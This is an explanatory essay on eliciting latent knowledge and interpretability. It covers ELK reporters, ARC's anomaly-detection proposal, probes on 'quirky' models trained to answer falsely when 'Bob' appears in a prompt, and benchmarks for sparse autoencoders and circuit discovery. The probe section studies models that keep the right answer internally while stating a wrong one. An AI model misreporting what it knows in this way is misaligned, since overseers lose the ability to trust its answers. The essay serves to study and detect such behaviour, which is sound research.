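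For example, imagine an operation that turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs work perfectly, but it can't digest ordinary food and will starve. Whether we should call the dog healthy depends on what we want for it, and labels about plain facts in ordinary cases don't seem to contain that information. We also can't just tell the reporter to reject mirror images, because a mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. If the argument is right, no method can offer both guarantees, but its proponents have not formally proved it.

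Critics point out that repetition can't create information, so either the original labels already settled the strange cases or the guarantees were impossible from the start. The proponents agree, since they meant the repetition to show that the guarantees are too strong. The critics' point also leads to a simpler argument, which is that for any finite set of labels, two possible concepts can agree on all of them and disagree about the next case. This is Goodman's problem of "green" and "grue", and it applies to all learning from examples. Image classifiers still learn to recognise new cats, because their training favours some ways of generalising over others. The argument therefore shows that labels aren't enough without some such preference, but it leaves open whether any preference is good enough.

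The reporter could also answer "unclear" about the dog. A system that looks for plans with a definite "yes" can avoid unclear cases, although recognising them may take some knowledge of our values. Christiano and colleagues likewise restrict the problem to questions with unambiguous answers. They require a reporter to distinguish a diamond that stayed where it was from a picture of one, but not to decide whether something assembled atom by atom counts as a strawberry.

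### Probes on models that answer falsely

Researchers have tested reporters, mostly linear probes, on "quirky" language models that they trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained the reporters on easy questions in truthful contexts, then tested them on harder questions and on prompts where the model answers falsely.

Simple probes generalised largely as hoped, especially in the middle layers. The model's own answers ranked true statements above false ones much less reliably on prompts with "Bob" than in truthful contexts. The best kind of probe closed 89% of that gap, and 75% when the questions were harder than those used to train it. A separate method, which looked for unusual internal activity and needed no examples of false answers, detected the untruthful cases with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

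These results are good evidence that a model can retain the right answer while giving a wrong one, and that a short translation can sometimes recover it. They are weaker evidence about the vault, because the researchers knew all the answers and the models had learned to misreport facts that people can express easily. Nothing in the set-up made translation long or imitation of the labellers short. A probe could fail in the way Christiano and colleagues fear only if the truth were harder to read from the activations than the labellers' beliefs were.

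Another method, contrast-consistent search, uses no labels. It looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values, which is a simple version of the consistency penalty. But if most people believe a statement, they usually disbelieve its negation, so consistency alone doesn't distinguish truth from popular belief. *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that such methods also struggle with multi-step reasoning, and proposes using mechanistic interpretability tools instead.

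Researchers at MATS, a research programme that trains newcomers to AI safety, used such tools to recover a secret word from a language model's activations. They had trained the model to give hints about the word without ever stating it. They could also recover the word by questioning the model in the ordinary way. Because the secret was a common English word, recovering it didn't require translating between different ontologies.

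### Does the diamond appear for the normal reason?

ARC has since moved away from training reporters with penalties. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes to explain why the predictor expects a diamond on camera, without translating its whole internal state:

1. Collect cases in which the diamond looks safe because it really is safe.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights and the inputs, of why it predicts a steady image in those cases.
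3. In a new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.

The normal explanation for an unchanging image of the diamond might be that light keeps reflecting from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same only because the robber chose a fake that looks right. The normal explanation fails even if the fake is an exact atomic copy, because the original atoms did not stay in place.

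ARC also suggests a test in the Game of Life. Two sensors are 50 cells apart in each direction, and a "glider", a pattern that moves diagonally, takes 200 steps to travel from one to the other. In every training case, the second sensor responds 200 steps after the first because a single glider passed both. The method should detect when two separate gliders produce the same timing by coincidence. ARC expects an ordinary trained classifier to solve tasks like this, since there is little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn. Such tasks would test whether explanations can detect the coincidences, not whether a penalty selects the right reporter.

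This approach no longer needs a translation for "diamond", but it needs a standard for when two predictions have the same explanation. A very detailed standard would count every new angle of light as a new explanation, while a very coarse one would give the real diamond and the fake the same explanation. Critics have also objected that the proposal could become impossible to refute. If we define the predictor's knowledge of a theft as the failure of the normal explanation, the method can never miss a theft that the predictor knows about. An independent account of explanation would answer this objection, and ARC is still trying to develop one.

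In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano describes ARC's current plan as two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that explaining what a trained network does is not much harder than training it, which he gives less than even odds. Nobody can yet analyse GPT-5.6's mechanism to predict, without running it, how often it will solve problems from a simple distribution. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI surpasses ARC's researchers.

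The Alignment Research Center has also set up a public contest for methods of estimating the behaviour of small networks with random weights. These networks have no learned knowledge to elicit, but researchers can use them to test a method of explanation before applying it to a trained predictor.

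## Testing which criterion finds the computation

To test whether a criterion finds what a network computes, we need a way to know the right answer. Researchers disagree about whether there is one right answer, several, or only more or less useful ones, so they also disagree about what such a test can show.

### One decomposition, several or none

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the view that there is a computation to find. They use the term *ur-explanation* for the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of its own learned structure. Any other explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching only the outputs is not enough. They define structure as compressibility, which connects truth with simplicity. A pendulum's movement has structure,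 for example, because an equation and a starting position can replace a long list of positions. A network that generalises must have learned some such structure from its data.

M and M* both pass this test of faithfulness on the sealed device, since each pair of inner variables matches the device's state at every step. To choose between them, we need a rule for what counts as a match, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the interpreter supplies part of that rule. They endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that we can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. Even a sparse autoencoder, which learns without labels, builds in the theory that features are sparse and linear.

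Peng and colleagues give a more specific reason to expect a single decomposition. Suppose someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day coins the word "sidewalktree". It shortens many descriptions, but describing a tree in a field now takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". A small vocabulary that has to cover varied situations therefore tends to include "tree" and "sidewalk" separately. Peng and colleagues point out that nearly all human languages have words for "river", "knee" and "drink". By this argument, whether there is a single best decomposition depends on how varied the data are, and we can check how varied they are.

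Williams and colleagues think several decompositions can be correct, depending on the level of detail a researcher needs. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only for researchers who assumed there was a single correct level.

A third position is that only usefulness matters. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, come close to it when they call an autoencoder's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model truly uses, though they say this only about sparse autoencoders. Someone who extended this view to every decomposition could call an attribution unhelpful but not false, and could not ask which of M and M* was correct if both were equally helpful.

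### Explaining how a system generalises

Geiger and colleagues propose a standard that people with any of these views could use: a good attribution helps us predict what the system will do in cases we haven't seen. They doubt we could ask for more than the control any successful alignment provides if we only wanted to explain one fixed behaviour of one fixed network. But we usually see a small sample of a system's behaviour, want to know how further training will change it, and have only a rough idea of where its task begins and ends.

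This works only if new inputs reach the right variable. When a child who has learned M with faces sees arrows, whatever carries B2 must respond to the arrows too. If the child fails with the arrows, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that B2 represented sameness within a limited domain at best.

The proposal lets experiments address a question about ontology. The experiments may not give a single answer, because the account that best predicts further learning may not best predict responses to new inputs. Geiger and colleagues expect that the right restrictions on alignment maps will differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

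### Networks with a planted algorithm

Another way to know which computation a network performs is to build the network to perform it. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns short programs into transformers that run them. Its networks don't represent trained ones well because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition.

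Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic networks by training them to copy Tracr's. They first chose which part of the new network should carry each variable of the program, then trained the network so that interchange interventions on that part had the same effect as in the program. Other parts could still affect the output, so the training also penalised any change in output when the activations of parts with no assigned variable were swapped. The weights of their 86 networks are distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks.

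In a comparison of circuit discovery methods on 16 of the networks, ACDC, which tests connections one at a time by intervention, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which trains a mask to keep only a few parts. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, which relied on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown which of the two was better. A method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients at several points did about as well as ACDC.

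All these methods look for small causal graphs, so the result supports measuring effects by intervention but doesn't show that small graphs are a better criterion than any other. The training may also have helped ACDC, because the networks had to pass every interchange test perfectly, which seems to have left them with very small gradients, and these put some rival methods at a disadvantage. Each network performs only one small task. When Gupta and colleagues set parts outside the planted circuit to zero, the output sometimes changed, so the networks may not follow the planted algorithms exactly, although zeroing is an unreliable test.

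Planting an algorithm also doesn't remove the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found in small networks. If we planted M by giving B1 and B2 separate attention heads, M* would still fit the network after translation. We would call M the right answer because we had given each of its variables its own part. The benchmark tests whether a method can recover variables that have their own parts, but ordinary training rarely separates variables this way.

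*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 of these networks to test explanations of what a circuit's parts do, instead of methods for locating the circuit. The researchers gave language model agents the planted circuit and asked what each part does. The best agent chose the right role from a list of five for 79% of the 163 parts, while always choosing the most common role would have scored 44%. The agents did worse at describing in words what a part does in its particular task, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. These descriptions are closer to what an ontology requires, since a role such as "combines its inputs" would fit both B2 and D2.

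### Planted features

The InterpBench networks contain too few features to test sparse autoencoders, so researchers have created artificial activations from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of entries and the correct average sparsity.

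A TopK autoencoder, which keeps exactly 20 entries on every input, recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. An autoencoder that kept 20 entries on average across a batch recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, even though it explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, where some features were much rarer, TopK recovered 43% and three other types recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common features.

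These failures don't show that sparsity is the wrong criterion. The planted features could have rebuilt the activations perfectly with the same average number of active entries, so the autoencoders that failed had not found the best sparse account. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) supports this interpretation. Its method computes a sparse combination for each input separately and recovers artificial features almost perfectly, even when some are much rarer than others.

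*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that more flexible methods can make a different mistake. Its artificial data contain 16,384 features, many arranged in hierarchies such as animal, dog and golden retriever. One type of autoencoder picks dictionary entries one at a time, choosing whichever best fits what remains of the activation. It rebuilt the activations well by exploiting the overlap between features, but didn't learn the features. The dictionaries had only 4,096 entries, so they couldn't represent every feature.

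Matryoshka autoencoders came closest to the planted features in this benchmark, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Their dictionaries are nested during training, which tends to put general features first. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, where the features had no hierarchy, Matryoshka autoencoders were among the types that recovered only 7–9% of the features. The two studies differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that an autoencoder does well when its assumptions match the planted structure. To apply this result to a language model, we would have to know which kind of structure the model has.

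For real models, researchers usually compare autoencoders by indirect scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of these scores and found serious faults in two, both of which measure the effect of removing selected entries. With some common settings, these two scores got worse as training went on. The most reliable score came from simple classifiers trained on a few entries at a time across 113 datasets. Chanin also compared four similar autoencoders using three random seeds, and on several scores a different autoencoder came first with each seed. Many published claims that one kind of sparsity penalty is better than another are based on differences of this size.

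*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) puts a structure in the environment instead of the network. Small transformers learned to predict sequences generated by a hidden process that moves between four states. Every network came within 0.02 nats per token of the best possible predictor (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The paper then tests whether the rule for moving between states can be recovered from the networks' activations.

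| How easily the symbols reveal the state | Error in the recovered rule | Error with shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| Easily | 0.114 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.355 |
| Hardly | About the same as with shuffled data | |

A network can predict almost perfectly without containing a recoverable copy of the states that produced its data. This agrees with the theory of natural latents, which guarantees a shared variable only if it can be inferred from each of several separate parts of the observations. When the symbols give little information about the state, a good predictor has to track the probability of each state instead.

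### Controls with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method for finding learned features should give clearly different results on it than on a trained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model described what each entry in the autoencoders' dictionaries responded to, and the researchers measured how well those descriptions identified the words that activated it. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers also replaced each input word's representation with new noise every time the word appeared.

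The likely explanation is that text is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given sentence. A random network scrambles its input but preserves much of this sparse structure, which an autoencoder can then recover. So the entries may be real features of the activations even though the network didn't learn them. The result suggests that sparsity and readable descriptions are not sufficient evidence of a learned ontology.

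Another measure did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect of more abstract features, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few words. Earlier work had also found clear differences between trained and random networks in one-layer language models and in networks that play chess, so the problem may be most serious for large language models.

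Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. One version fixed the directions of its entries at random, another fixed the patterns that activate them, and a third let each direction move only a limited distance from a random start. They report the following scores on language models.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
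| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification from a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits of the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Training could still have shaped the directions a good deal in the version with limited movement. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a component of 0.6 along some learned direction. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Even so, the comparison between versions shows that an autoencoder gains little on the usual scores by finding directions far from where it started.

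Linear alignment maps have done better under this kind of control. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, rotations aligned an algorithm with a language model only as the model learned the task, whereas more powerful maps also aligned it with random networks.

### Agreement between random seeds

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers set by a seed. If a network has true features and the method finds them, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose compared autoencoders with 131,000 entries for one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. TopK autoencoders, which did best on the planted features, agreed less across seeds than those trained with an ordinary sparsity penalty.

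In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 dictionary entries, on the same layer of GPT-2 to see which features recur. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, but most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The average may be higher here because the dictionaries are smaller and unstable features tend to be rare, but the models also differ.

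Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features. These results favour sparsity as a way of finding a common core of features, and they fit the finding by Peng and colleagues that many features persist as dictionaries grow.

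Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Each run divided that region along different directions. We can't choose between these rival decompositions by allowing only linear maps, because a linear map can convert any one of them into the others. *Beyond SAEs* reports that choosing the active entries separately for each input greatly improves agreement between seeds, which suggests that some of the variation comes from the training method.

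Agreement across seeds is weak evidence on its own. Principal component analysis always gives the same directions for the same data, so it would pass this test, but its directions rarely carried over between the text collections that Peng and colleagues compared. A method should find similar features across both seeds and datasets before we treat those features as belonging to the network.

### New inputs, errors and edits

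The proposal by Geiger and colleagues calls for an account to make predictions about cases that were not used to choose it. They cite a 2025 study in which Jing Huang and others used linear maps to locate an algorithm's variables in a language model. Checking whether these variables behaved as expected helped predict whether the model would succeed on unfamiliar versions of a task. For example, if the task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, an unfamiliar version might give the price in Turkish lira. The model tended to succeed when it applied the algorithm it already used to the new input.

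This result supports simple translations, and it comes closer than the other tests to what Geiger and colleagues want. Gao and colleagues' prediction about long lists similarly supports small causal graphs. But neither experiment compared two ontologies that fitted the original inputs equally well. To choose between two such ontologies, we need a situation where their predictions differ.

Errors could provide a test. Williams and colleagues recommend studying how systems break down, because different algorithms can produce different patterns of errors. Suppose a system performs the task with shapes and faces using stored truth tables, and one entry for an inner variable becomes corrupted. In M, a wrong entry for B2 affects one combination of faces whatever the shapes are, so four of the 16 possible inputs give the wrong answer. In M*, a wrong entry for D2 affects only one input. If a system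 kept making mistakes with two smiling faces, whatever the shapes, that would be evidence for M. The test assumes that faults affect single entries, and we would need independent evidence for that.

A successful edit is evidence for a decomposition only if a comparable edit with arbitrary parts would have failed. In the VPD experiments, changing one parameter component turned emoticons into surprised faces, which supported the proposed account of where that component acts. But Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random autoencoders worked as well as ordinary autoencoders for targeted edits.

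### How the criteria compare

The table shows the results for each criterion on each test, including results from work on parameter components, modularity and causal graphs. Blank cells mark combinations that none of these studies tested.

| Criterion | Planted answer | Random control | Repeated runs | New inputs or edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum description length | | | | |
| Activation sparsity | Recovers almost none or almost all features, depending on the method | Similar scores for trained and random networks | 30% to 75% of features recur | Partly random autoencoders do as well |
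| Short descriptions of weights | Recovers the parts of toy networks | | Weak agreement | One edit worked, with side effects |
| Modularity | | Random maps find almost no modules | | |
| Simple causal graphs | Recovers planted circuits best by intervention | | Searches return different circuits | Predicted failures on long lists |
| Linear translation | Can report a variable the model doesn't use | Fit improves only with training | | Helped to predict success on new versions of a task |
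| Natural latents | Hidden states recoverable only if the data reveal them | One similarity score was higher for random networks | | |

The first row is surprisingly empty, although description length is the most general criterion. The experiments by Abudy and colleagues don't fill it because they tested short networks rather than short accounts of existing networks. Activation sparsity has the most failures in the table, but it has also been tested the most, and criteria with blank cells might do no better if tested.

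### Does training favour simple solutions?

If training tends to produce simple networks, we have a reason to expect simple accounts of them to be true. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the principles that let us describe a task briefly may be the ones a good learner uses to solve it. They cite evidence that some networks first memorise their examples and later replace memorisation with an algorithm that works on new examples. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that some networks learn real algorithms, but say others may memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

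Evidence also suggests that networks are biased toward simple functions before any training. In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis gave a small network random weights many times and recorded which function it computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones. A counting argument makes this plausible. If a solution requires 10 weights to be correct to 8 bits each and leaves the rest free, random weights will produce it with probability about 2⁻⁸⁰. If it requires 20 such weights, the probability falls to about 2⁻¹⁶⁰.

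Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* makes this idea precise by measuring how much a solution's weights can vary without raising the error much. Suppose we accept any weights whose error is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of acceptable weights shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the *learning coefficient*. If the error is a² + b² for two weights a and b, both must be close to zero and λ = 1. If the error is just a², then b is free and λ = ½. A smaller λ means a simpler solution, in the sense that fewer weights have to be exactly right.

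For a learner that follows Bayes's rule, the theory shows that the solution with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n

is favoured, apart from smaller terms, where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss per example. This closely resembles a two-part code, with nL for the data and λ log n for the weights. With a million examples, lowering λ by ½ saves about 10 bits. The balance shifts as data accumulate. If one solution has a λ that is lower by 10 but loses an extra 0.01 nats per example, it wins until there are about 9,100 examples, and the more accurate solution wins after that.

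The theory therefore gives a measure of simplicity based on the network's own weights rather than on a programming language chosen by the researcher. It also explains how a network with millions of weights can count as simple. But engineers train networks by gradient descent, which only partly resembles Bayesian learning. And weights that can vary without affecting the loss can still contain leftover or redundant mechanisms, so a network with a low λ may not have a simple causal graph.

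The main difficulty in using the learning coefficient λ to choose between M and M* is that it depends on a network's weights and not on how we describe them, so two descriptions of the same device have the same λ. A preference for simple functions doesn't help either, because the circuits compute the same function. We could use the theory to predict whether training is more likely to produce a network wired like M or one wired like M*, but to use that prediction we would first need a rule for deciding which networks count as wired like M, such as a restriction to linear alignment maps.
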